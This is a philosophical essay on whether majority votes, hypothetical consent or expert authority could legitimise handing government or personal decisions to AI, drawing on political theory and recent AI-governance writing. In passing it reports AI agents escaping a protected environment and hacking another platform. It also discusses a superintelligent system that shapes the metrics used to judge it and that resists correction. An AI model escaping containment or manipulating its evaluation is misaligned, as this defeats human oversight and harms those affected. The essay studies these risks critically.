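Suppose the government keeps a workable way to end the national handover, puts the plan to a vote, and wins with 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent haven't given permission, but the system will set their taxes and command their army too. If consent always worked like a patient's signature on a form, the government would have permission only from the citizens who voted yes. Defenders of majority rule think a fair vote can give a government authority over everybody, including those who voted no.

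### Why each citizen can't have a veto

If the government treated citizens the way a surgeon treats patients, it could go ahead only after every one of them had agreed. A patient who refuses an operation stops only her own. A citizen who refused the handover would stop it for the whole country, and in a large group somebody will refuse almost anything. If each resident of a town of 10,000 had a 99.9 per cent chance of saying yes, independently of the others, the chance of a unanimous yes would be

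0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. People could also sell their vetoes. Someone who didn't mind the handover at all might refuse until the government paid her.

Informed consent fits public projects badly in other ways too. A surgeon knows who her patient is, but nobody can list everyone a new chemical plant might affect. A patient also usually says yes or no to a treatment that someone else has proposed, whereas citizens have a claim to help decide what the options are. A government that asks only "Handover, yes or no?" has already ruled out options such as a five-year trial or a system that only gives advice. Informed consent still suits a company's dealings with individual customers. The veto problem doesn't arise in the personal handover, because nobody else loses the service if the woman says no.

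### Where a majority gets its authority

John Locke thought that people who form a political community thereby agree to accept what the majority decides, because a community that waited for unanimity could hardly ever act. If so, majority rule rests on consent, but few living people have ever given it. David Hume pointed out that most people are born into their country and can't easily leave. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

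Equality seems a better basis for majority rule. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, only simple majority rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one changed vote break a tie. On this account, the vote gives the government a mandate but not the losers' consent. The losers still have a reason to accept the result, because nobody's opinion counted for more than theirs.

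Democratic theorists usually attach conditions to majority rule. Every vote must count equally. Opponents must be able to argue their case in public, so a government that hid the AI system's worst test results couldn't claim a mandate. The majority must respect the basic rights of the people it outvotes, and those people must have a real chance to reverse the decision later.

Losing a vote is tolerable in large part because the result can be reversed later. Someone who loses a vote on pensions can spend the next four years persuading her neighbours, and the winners have a reason to treat her decently because they may lose next time. After an irreversible handover of control to AI, persuading her neighbours could not undo the result.

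Democracies make some decisions that nobody can undo, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir or sending soldiers to war, and few people think a majority could never authorize them. But villagers who lose their homes to a reservoir can still vote to remove the government that built it. After a permanent handover of control to AI, citizens' votes would no longer affect the budget or the army. Germany's constitution guards against a similar danger by barring any amendment that would abolish democracy, whatever majority supports it.

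Irreversibility also weakens the argument from equality. May's proof assumes that a voting rule should treat both options alike. That is hard to defend when a country that rejects the handover can still approve it next year, but can never undo an approval. Rousseau thought that the graver the decision, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. A two-thirds rule would give opponents extra weight by letting 34 per cent of voters block the handover, but they would block it only until the next vote.

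Even a unanimous vote excludes people who aren't born yet. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) considers the argument that altering the genes of future generations requires their consent, and concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict the practice. If he is right, the missing consent of future people may not rule out handing control to AI either. But they would still have grounds to complain that today's voters used their say over the budget to abolish the one they would have grown up with.

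### Proposals to ask the public first

Several campaigners want the public to decide much earlier, before companies build the systems that might take control. Lazar, a philosopher, and Pascal, who advised the Biden White House, call for a "democratic greenlight" in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). They argue that people in a democracy should decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, and that public debate has dealt only with guardrails to limit the harm. They define AGI as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can hold a technology back.

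They think AI companies can't meet this demand by consulting people, because a company that invites comments still decides which questions are open. They want strong public oversight and a publicly funded alternative to the companies' research.

Lazar and Pascal also describe how a country might cede control without ever voting on it. If AGI is better than people at governing, officials will want it to make and enforce rules. Later they will be tempted to let it choose which tasks to pursue, and eventually to let it set society's priorities. They argue that keeping humans formally in charge wouldn't help much, since decades of work on automation have shown that people make poor overseers at critical moments. In another version of the essay, *AGI and Democracy*, they add that the habit of deferring to such systems might become irreversible. If they are right, a vote to build AGI wouldn't be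 enough, because approving that wouldn't mean approving the later steps, which, unlike the national handover, have no set date on which people could vote.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in late 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. Because the statement requires both conditions, a majority couldn't lift the ban while scientists still thought the technology unsafe. Similarly, an ethics committee has to approve a medical trial before researchers ask anyone to join it. But the statement doesn't define buy-in. It might mean a referendum or just a steady lead in the polls, and a government could hardly claim the same authority from each.

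Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Institute, comes closest to demanding everyone's agreement. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent companies from building AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. He allows that people may eventually choose to build "more sovereign systems" that act less like tools and more like wise benefactors, but only once they know how to do it safely. He calls this decision irreversible and thinks "humanity as a whole" should make it deliberately, not let a race between companies and nations settle it by default. He therefore objects to how the choice is being made more than to the choice itself. But there is no world parliament to make such a decision, and the measures he proposes for now, such as legal limits on computing power, depend on national governments and treaties.

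In the launch announcement for the Statement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Aguirre complains that no developer has been "asking humanity if this is OK". He adds that the Institute did ask, and that people found it unacceptable, but the Institute had polled Americans, not humanity as a whole.

In *Crossed Wires*, published in Daily Maverick in 2026, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a referendum on AI, though he admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". He argues that governments can ban poisons because the harm is fairly easy to measure, but nobody can trace how an AI system has nudged someone's opinions. He concludes that the public has a legitimate claim to a say in how a system that shapes billions of lives is governed.

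The wording of the question would strongly affect the vote. Voters might support "using AI to cut waste in government" and reject "letting an AI system set the budget permanently", even though a government could use either phrase to describe the same national handover.

In a 2016 interview, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never set up the board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* recounts the interview in an opinion piece that calls building superintelligence without people's consent a form of tyranny.

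### A lawsuit instead of a vote

In November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they claim that the companies are exposing the public to catastrophic risks that the companies acknowledge, up to the death of every human being, and can't protect the public because they don't fully understand the systems they build. One of their examples is an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform days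 before OpenAI found out.

The nonprofits' main legal argument concerns harm. They accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and deny that any industry has a right to regulate itself when its products are this dangerous, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News. A message on the plaintiffs' behalf that Sommer (2026) shared online comes closer to an argument about consent. It describes a halt as necessary to "preserve humankind's ability to decide for itself" how AI shapes the future.

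Four nonprofits and a judge aren't a majority either, and people who want the next model would get no vote on the halt. The best democratic defence of the lawsuit is that a halt would leave the question open. Legislators could still let development resume by passing a statute that expressly authorizes it, because under California's Civil Code nothing so authorized counts as a nuisance. If the companies go ahead and the plaintiffs' worst fears come true, legislators may no longer be able to decide anything.

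State governments, which do answer to voters, have also gone to court. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, but most of the people those models affect don't live in Florida.

### Peoples who can refuse

The United Nations has endorsed a kind of consent that a group gives as a whole. Under its 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, governments may not move Indigenous peoples off their land without their free, prior and informed consent. Governments must also consult them in good faith to obtain their consent before approving a mine or similar project on that land. "Free" rules out pressure and manipulation, and "prior" means the government has to ask before work starts. Each people decides through its own institutions, so no individual member has a veto. Some governments think they only have to seek a people's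 agreement to a mine, while many Indigenous leaders think the people as a whole may refuse.

This model shows that a group can consent without being unanimous. It also poses a problem for defenders of national majorities, because it exists partly to stop a national majority from outvoting a smaller people about that people's own land. The 40 per cent who vote against the handover can't easily claim the same protection, since they share only an opinion. An Indigenous people within the country might claim it if the system would decide what happens to their land. The neighbouring country, which has its own institutions and territory, might make a similar claim.

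### Consent to cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles released by aircraft high in the atmosphere. A single rich country could probably afford it, and nobody could opt out of the effects. Under the Oxford Principles, which British academics drew up in 2009, researchers should notify and consult the people their experiments affect, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent, though often they couldn't.

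In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later experiment with such particles. The flight would have released none. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami organizations in four countries, objected to the whole line of research and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The balloon posed almost no physical danger, so the Saami Council was objecting to the first step towards something much larger. Lazar and Pascal do the same when they ask for a vote on AGI before anyone has built it.

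In 2012 a company put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada to feed plankton. Residents of the Haida village of Old Massett had voted to fund the project. Guujaaw, then president of the Haida Nation, said the villagers had believed they were supporting a salmon project and wouldn't have agreed if they had known of the possible harms. Even a perfectly informed vote would have authorized only the use of the village's own money, because the villagers couldn't give permission on behalf of everyone else who depends on the ocean.

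Geoengineering would also be hard to stop. If governments masked several degrees of warming for decades and then suddenly stopped, most of that warming would return within years. A later generation could be legally free to end the programme but unable to end it safely, just as a country could be legally free to take budgeting back from an AI but have nobody left who could write a budget.

### Who gets a vote

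Suppose the country in the national handover has 50 million voters and its neighbours have 200 million. Sixty per cent of voters at home and 30 per cent of those abroad support the handover. It wins easily in the country, but across the region only 90 million of 250 million voters support it, or 36 per cent. Both counts are fair to everyone they include. A vote can't settle which count to use, because someone has to decide who may take part before the vote.

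Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it would give foreigners a vote on a country's interest rates and school syllabus. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that including everyone whom a decision might *possibly* affect would mean giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. A narrower rule would count only people whom the decision puts in serious danger or places under someone else's power.

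Under the narrower rule, a national vote might be enough to hand over the budget, which mostly concerns the country's own citizens. Defence is different, because the neighbours would live beside an army that no human commanded. Countries don't normally vote on each other's generals, but they can negotiate with a government, and voters can replace a government that threatens its neighbours. A treaty that let the neighbours inspect the system and object to certain uses of it would be a more realistic protection than giving them a vote.

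Superintelligence could endanger everyone, so the narrower rule would include the whole world. Haggstrom's demand for a solid majority of the world's population counts each person equally, but China and India together have more than a third of that population. Requiring every government to agree would bring back the original problem, with vetoes held by about 200 countries instead of millions of citizens. As a compromise, many European Union decisions need the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's people. A similar rule for the world would prevent either a few large countries or many tiny ones from deciding for everyone. But it would still count a dictator's signature as the agreement of people he has never allowed to vote.

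### Saying no for everyone

Supporters of rapid development can reply that holding back also imposes risks nobody agreed to. Bostrom argues for treating superintelligence like surgery because some people will die of diseases that better AI might have cured. Nobody has asked those people whether they are willing to wait. A country that stops may also face a rival that didn't. According to Tuoi Tre News, the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears falling behind China. The same reply comes up in the geoengineering debate, because nobody asked the people of low-lying islands to consent to the warming they might want to reverse.

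Failing to invent a medicine doesn't usually wrong the people it would have saved, so it doesn't need their consent. This argument applies to developers who choose to hold back, but it is less convincing as a defence of a ban, because a government that forbids a willing company to treat a willing patient interferes with both and needs some authority to do so.

The reply is therefore a stronger objection to individual vetoes than to majority rule. If every option puts some people at risk against their will, we can't require unanimous consent for any of them, and an equal vote is a fair way to choose. But waiting and handing over control need not require the same majority. A country that waits can reconsider every year, although the delay is irreversible for people who die during it. A simple majority could reasonably authorize a two-year delay, or a handover of the budget that lapses at the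 next election. A permanent handover by the same majority is much harder to justify, since part of the losers' reason to accept defeat is that they might win the next vote.

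## The view that consent is the wrong test

Even a fair majority vote doesn't mean that people who voted no or weren't born yet have consented. Still, most people think some governments have a right to rule even those who never agreed to them. One explanation is that this right depends on whether a government can justify an arrangement to everyone who has to live under it, rather than on their consent.

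Requiring good reasons instead of consent suits transformative choices rather well. People can't give fully informed consent to handing control to AI if they can't foresee life afterwards. But a government can still have a duty to give them good reasons for the handover, and that duty can continue long after a vote.

### Agreements that nobody made

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people who must agree on the basic principles of their society before they know who they will be in it. They don't know their talents, wealth or convictions, so each has to consider how everyone would fare. Rawls thought they would agree that each person should have as much political liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else, and that inequalities in wealth and power are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. This is hypothetical consent, meaning agreement that people would give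 under stated conditions, whether or not they have given it.

The national handover would probably fail the first principle. It treats citizens equally, since none of them would have a say over the budget or the army, but they could all have more political liberty without it. A government might answer that people who didn't know their place in society would give up some liberty to avoid famine or conquest, but it would then have to show that the country faced one of those threats.

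The legal philosopher Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose you own a painting and on Monday, not knowing its value, you would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday you discover that it is worth far more. A court couldn't fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have accepted that price on Monday. If you had actually agreed to sell on Monday, that would be a strong reason to hold you to the deal, even though it was a mistake. Dworkin concluded that appealing to an imaginary agreement only draws attention to other reasons, which have to persuade by themselves.

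Citizens who would have approved the handover while knowing little about it are like the owner on Monday. If they later find they have lost something they value, the government can't hold them to an approval they never gave.

Dworkin accepted that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds an unconscious, bleeding man may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree, and the decision remains justified even if the man later changes his religion and condemns it. But a government can't easily rely on this justification, because its citizens are conscious and it can ask them.

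In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, Stark (2000) replies that Dworkin's objection misunderstands Rawls's aim. She separates the question whether political principles are justified from the question whether people must obey them. Hypothetical consent is relevant only to the first, and Rawls based the duty to obey on a natural duty to support just institutions. Stark also quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that giving everyone sufficient reason to accept their political system is "as close as we can come to making this involuntary condition voluntary".

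Stark's reply defends Rawls better than it would help a government planning a handover to AI, because on her account the government would still need a separate basis for enforcing the arrangement. Nagel was writing about a condition that people are born into and mostly can't leave, but the handover hasn't happened yet, so the country can still offer its present citizens a choice.

### Reasons that nobody could reasonably reject

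In the test proposed by the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people know who they are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, the test is whether an act fits principles that no one could reasonably reject. A person can't reasonably reject a burden if every alternative puts a heavier one on someone else. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so many small objections can't add up to outweigh a large one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. On Scanlon's test, we must save Ann. In the national handover, slightly lower taxes for millions of people couldn't justify leaving one pensioner destitute.

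People can object to more than a loss of well-being. In one example, officials have to clear hazardous waste from a city. If they warn the public, a few curious people will climb the barriers and get hurt. Fewer people would be injured if the officials kept the work secret. Scanlon's followers think the officials should give the warning anyway, because everyone has reason to object when officials hide a danger from people they consider too foolish to know about it. A citizen could also object that handing control to AI leaves her no say, even if it makes her richer. Her agreement isn't required, but her loss of choice counts against the arrangement.

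The test also covers people who aren't born yet, since we can ask whether they could reasonably object to what we do now. But a handover would affect which people meet and have children, so some people with complaints about it might not have existed otherwise.

### Before or after the outcome is known

Bob benefits from cars all his life and then dies in an accident that is nobody's fault. A rule that permitted driving was a good bet for him beforehand, but in hindsight he would have been better off if nobody had driven. Scanlon originally judged principles by how things turn out for each person, but he later changed his mind, crediting work by the philosopher Johann Frick.

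In one of Frick's examples, which Rüger examines, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors choose a vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. If life in full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, the second vaccine is worth

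0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

to each child, so beforehand it is the better choice for all of them. But about 1,000 children will die, and each of them will have a much stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg. Judged afterwards, the doctors should choose the first vaccine. Frick adds a third, which is certain to save 999,000 children unharmed and certain to fail for 1,000 whom the doctors can already name. Those children have a decisive objection even beforehand.

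Rüger objects to judging beforehand. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at the one weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones and leave those hostages disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, you should save her under Scanlon's test. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. Shooting at the weak box then has an expected value of about 9.62 for each hostage, and shooting at the strong ones about 9.52, so judging beforehand favours the killing. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a moral difference, and that seems right.

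Even if a government can show that the handover is a good bet for everyone, a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin for each person in a country of 50 million means about 50,000 ruined people, and telling them that the odds were good is a poor answer. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging beforehand can't even explain why they should be compensated. Budgets also rarely spread risk evenly. A woman who lives on a disability payment can see that cuts might fall on her, so her position is closer to that of the children whom the doctors can name. The calculation also needs a figure for what life under the system is worth, and nobody has one.

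### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argued that subjecting your will to somebody else's can be justified because a legitimate authority provides a service. It has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following its directives than by following your own judgement. For example, you already have reason not to poison your guests. If a food inspector knows more than you about wild mushrooms, you do better to obey her, even if you never agreed to obey her and can't follow her reasoning. Raz added that acting rightly in the matter must be more important than deciding for yourself, which is usually not the case when choosing a husband.

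On this account, we would judge each part of the national handover separately. Citizens already have reason to defend one another and to pay for hospitals. If the system helped them do so better than ministers could, it might have authority over those decisions without a vote. But a people may have reason to decide for itself how much to spend on the old and how much on the young, even if it decides badly. The system might then have authority over how to raise a given sum in taxes, but not over what to spend it on.

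Raz acknowledged that many readers found his account implausible. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that it fails to capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate, which is a serious gap in an account that might be used to replace democratic decisions. The account also gives citizens little help unless they can tell whether they are doing better by obeying.

### Rost's six tests

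*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives two reasons why people might not be able to tell whether an AI system with great influence had been good for their country. The system would change so much that they would struggle to work out how the country would have done without it. It could also anticipate and shape the measures they used to judge it.

Rost applies six tests to a superintelligent system with a limited role in government. This arrangement is more cautious than the national handover because people can override or dissolve it and must reauthorize it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

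| Test | Question | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face sanctions? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
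| Non-domination | Can people contest its power, even if it never abuses that power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A structural failure is one that persists however engineers build the system. Rost thinks several systems that check one another might solve the resilience problem, and that independent reviewers could enforce limits on the system's role. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to fix, because theories of both assume that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. For example, legislators can read a central bank's minutes, question its governor and appoint a new one, so if the minutes are obscure,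 the other checks still work. But all these checks require someone who can judge the bank's performance, so they would all fail for a system so far beyond its overseers that none of them could judge it.

Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. People could have understood the program if the developer had disclosed how it worked. Rost expects a superintelligent system to be different, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that humans can't. But greater ability alone doesn't imply this. A system might govern better because it reads more and works faster, while a patient person could still check each step of its reasoning. Rost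 accepts that if the problem is only hidden reasoning, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical problem.

The tests come largely from democratic theory, so one might suspect that a superintelligent ruler is bound to fail them. Rost answers that human institutions get varied results, and that central banks, for instance, largely pass the accountability test. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any ruler far more capable than its subjects could pass them.

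### Decisions that people must keep

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) draws on American administrative law, because Congress has long given power to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from their purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. Agencies must give their true reasons, not ones they made up afterwards, and let the public comment on new rules. A judge who can't tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence. Caputo suggests that humans might have to design some rules themselves, such as those on the military use of autonomous AI, or closely supervise an AI that designs them.

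Caputo is writing about regulating AI and calls these lessons preliminary, but they would rule out much of the national handover. "Run the budget well" gives a system almost no principle to follow, whereas "reduce the debt without cutting pensions" gives it one. The demand for true reasons is harder to apply to AI. Caputo hopes that tools for examining AI systems will let people learn a system's reasons better than they can learn an official's. Rost is less hopeful, because current methods identify individual features of a model without explaining its decisions.

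*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that governments may never leave to AI, however capable it becomes. A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human has to take part in making each of these decisions and answer for it, and reviewing the result later isn't enough. Having a second AI system check the first isn't enough either, because an AI system can't bear responsibility.

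Their argument applies even if AI systems make good decisions. They accept that such systems can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but they worry that the better a system performs, the harder it becomes for anyone to overrule it, until human review is a formality. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

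This proposal would forbid the national handover even if every citizen voted for it, since armies use coercive power and many budget decisions have irreversible consequences. Engin and colleagues count consent among the conditions of legitimate government, but they don't think it can authorize everything. The boundary of the core is unclear. Parking fines use coercive power too, so a literal reading might cover most of what governments do. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work.

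### The reply from defenders of consent

The philosopher David Estlund describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that someone has a right to rule because they know more. A dietitian may know what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to decide your meals. Raz could agree, because people have reason to decide for themselves what to eat. But the objection also applies where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself. Rost explains that showing a system produces better policies doesn't establish that it has a right to impose them. The Wisconsin court made a similar distinction when it allowed COMPAS to inform a sentence but not determine it.

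Defenders of consent can also point out that someone has to judge whether a justification is good. If citizens can't follow the system's reasons or measure its results, they may have to rely on the system's own claim that it deserves to govern. Rost suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes. For example, a system might be allowed to run flood defences but not to decide what the whole budget is for.

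Supporters of justification can answer that consent has the same weakness, because people who can't follow the system's reasons can't give informed consent to its rule. This objection is fair when applied to the first vote, but weaker against a continuing power to withdraw. A citizen can vote to end the handover because she dislikes living under it, even if she can't say where the system went wrong. To reject its authority on Raz's grounds, she would have to work out whether she would do better without it. Good reasons and a good record might show that a country would be wise to accept the handover, but they don't explain why its government could go ahead without asking its citizens.

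## Whether one can choose rationally without knowing what the outcome will be like

When a government asks its citizens to vote on a handover, they must judge a life none of them has lived. Paul argues that people can't make such choices rationally in the standard way, by comparing expected values. If she is right, the woman considering the personal handover and the voters considering the national one need another way to decide.

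Paul's argument is about how people reason, so it doesn't imply that they will choose badly. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, illustrates the difference between choosing well and reasoning well. In the example, rain is likely and you hate getting wet, so taking an umbrella is the best choice, but you take one only because you always try to dress like Mary Poppins. Someone who accepts Dracula's offer might likewise do what is best for her, but on Paul's account she couldn't have worked that out beforehand.

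### Learning from people who have done it

You probably don't know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but you know enough to refuse it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, conclude from cases like this that a person can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet", which other philosophers call the mystery box. Entry is free, and customers have an experience inside that almost none of them has had before. Thousands have tried it, and all of them valued it greatly. It would be sensible for a newcomer to go in, even with no idea what happens there.

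People can also learn whether an experience is likely to be good or bad from what they see and from similar experiences. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog on a beach, but a dog bounding about and chasing seagulls is clearly having a good time. Someone who hates anchovies and soy sauce has reason to expect she will hate Vegemite, an intensely salty spread. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves the work has some idea of whether parenthood would suit him. Dougherty and colleagues point out that if evidence like this didn't count, it would be hard to accept even a first date rationally, since it might lead to children.

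Pettigrew shows how to put such evidence into the sum. You list the values that an outcome might turn out to have for you, estimate the chance of each from other people's reports, and take the average. Suppose you are thinking of adopting a child and are certain to succeed if you apply. In his invented figures, 30 per cent of parents value being a parent at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. Adopting is then worth

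0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

so if staying childless is worth 0, you shouldn't apply. The same method would replace the unknown *x* in the vampire calculation with an average.

Paul doesn't altogether reject relying on evidence about other people. In what she calls *reflective replacement*, a person recognizes that she can't imagine the outcome and deliberately uses such evidence instead of her own imagined estimate. Paul told Dougherty and colleagues that relying on reports can be rational in a case as simple as the closet, but that people who have had a transformative experience often disagree widely about its value.

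Paul's deeper objection is that a person who chooses this way doesn't make the choice her own. She warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". In one example, Anne has always expected children to make her miserable, but decides to have one because the evidence shows that it would be best for her. Paul finds this bizarre. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Anne has simply learned something about what would satisfy her own preferences. Pettigrew adds that she is unlike a man who adopts society's moral rules because he lacks the courage to follow his own. Other parents' reports are evidence of how Anne would value parenthood, whereas society's rules aren't evidence of what the man values.

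These replies seem right, although many people share Paul's discomfort. In a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oktar and Lombrozo asked people to choose between a romantic partner who was a better match on paper and one who felt right. Most leaned towards the one who felt right, even though they had been told to assume that the matching method was accurate. This shows that people want to make such choices by feel, but not that using the data would be irrational.

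### Whose figures apply

Averages can mislead people who aren't typical. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't expect a 50 per cent chance of finding the experience miraculous. If she doesn't know that epidurals make a difference, she won't know that the 50 per cent figure is wrong for her. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people facing a transformative choice are often in this position, because they can't tell which group they belong to.

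Using averages from the wrong group can reverse the answer. Suppose that among adoptive parents with plenty of family support, only 10 per cent value parenthood at −12, while 60 per cent value it at 3 and 30 per cent at 10. The average is now 3.6, so someone with that support should apply to adopt.

Moss also holds that an estimate of probability can be a reason to act only if it amounts to knowledge, and that high stakes make such knowledge harder to achieve because more of the groups a person might belong to become relevant. Pettigrew objects that the problem isn't special to new experiences. Suppose a doctor proposes a treatment that cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial and made the rest much worse. The doctor can't rule out that her patient belongs to a group that does badly, so by Moss's rule the trial gives her no reason to prescribe the treatment, which seems too strict. The patient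 could still reasonably ask who took part in the trial.

The woman in the personal handover should ask the company the same question. If most of its satisfied customers are retired, she can learn little from their reports about how the system would affect a career at 35. She should also ask what happened to the people who left. Since the system may have changed what its customers want, she might learn more by watching how they live than by asking whether they are glad they signed up.

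Voters in the national handover can't ask or watch anyone who has been through one. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher who wrote about transformative decisions before Paul did, observes in *Big Decisions* (2006) that marriage is rare in one person's life but common in a population, so institutions can study it. The closest precedent for a national handover may be giving an independent central bank control over interest rates, but people run central banks, and legislators can change the law that governs them.

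The first country to cede control to AI would provide some evidence for the second, but it isn't obvious who could report on its behalf. Its finance ministry might publish excellent growth figures, but the AI would probably have compiled them. Citizens would disagree about whether life had improved. Moss's problem would also come up, because a rich island's experience might be a poor guide for a large country with hostile neighbours.

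Dougherty and colleagues accept that evidence can be too thin or too messy to support a precise estimate. In an example they borrow, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to estimate how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. They are right that this difficulty has nothing to do with transformation, but voters with evidence like this would still be unable to make a precise estimate.

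### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether one wants to discover what the outcome is like and who one would become. A woman considering parenthood can ask whether she wants that discovery, instead of how good her life as a parent would be. In Pettigrew's account of this solution, the options and probabilities stay the same, but the values measure only how much she wants each discovery. If she values discovering parenthood at 8 and discovering what the next twenty years would bring without children at 5, she should try to have a child. She doesn't need to know whether she would enjoy parenthood, because she can want to find out what it is like either way.

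This works well for trying durian. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, thinks it suits trying new tastes when doing so is safe and nothing else important is at stake, but is much less convincing for large decisions about how to live. A woman who had a child mainly to find out what motherhood was like would leave the child out of her reasons. Paul could answer that this is a moral objection, not an objection to her rationality, and that a purely selfish choice would have the same fault. That answer defends the theory, but it doesn't make curiosity a good enough reason to have a child.

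Curiosity also gives little guidance when every option is new. Capps (2018) argues in *Even Worse Than It Seems* that philosophers have mostly compared one transformative option with a familiar life, and that the problem remains when a person must choose among several. A country whose neighbours had all handed over control to AI might face such a choice, since refusing would also lead to a life nobody had tried.

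The woman in the personal handover may be curious about living under the system, and that is a good reason to try it, but mainly as a trial. After a year or two she would have found out much of what she wanted to know, and curiosity would no longer give her a reason to continue. If she can't leave, she will have given up a great many decisions to satisfy that curiosity.

Curiosity is a worse reason for a national handover than for a personal choice, because other people have to live with the result. Explorers may risk their own lives out of curiosity, but they shouldn't take along passengers who agreed to a different trip. Akhlaghi's right to find out who one will become doesn't justify the handover either. It protects people from interference with their own lives, so the 40 per cent who voted no could invoke it against the majority.

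### Aspiring to something one only half understands

Someone who takes up wine tasting can't yet appreciate what she hopes to appreciate. The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks the learner can still be rational, because she has what Callard calls *proleptic* reasons, which are provisional reasons based on a dim, second-hand grasp of something good. She gradually comes to value good wine for itself, and better reasons replace the ones she started with. She helps to produce this change herself by paying attention and practising.

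Callard treats parenthood in much the same way. Would-be parents often spend years thinking about having a child, reading, and spending time with other people's children, even though the decision may look like a leap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her description of the decision as "embedded in a longer transformative journey".

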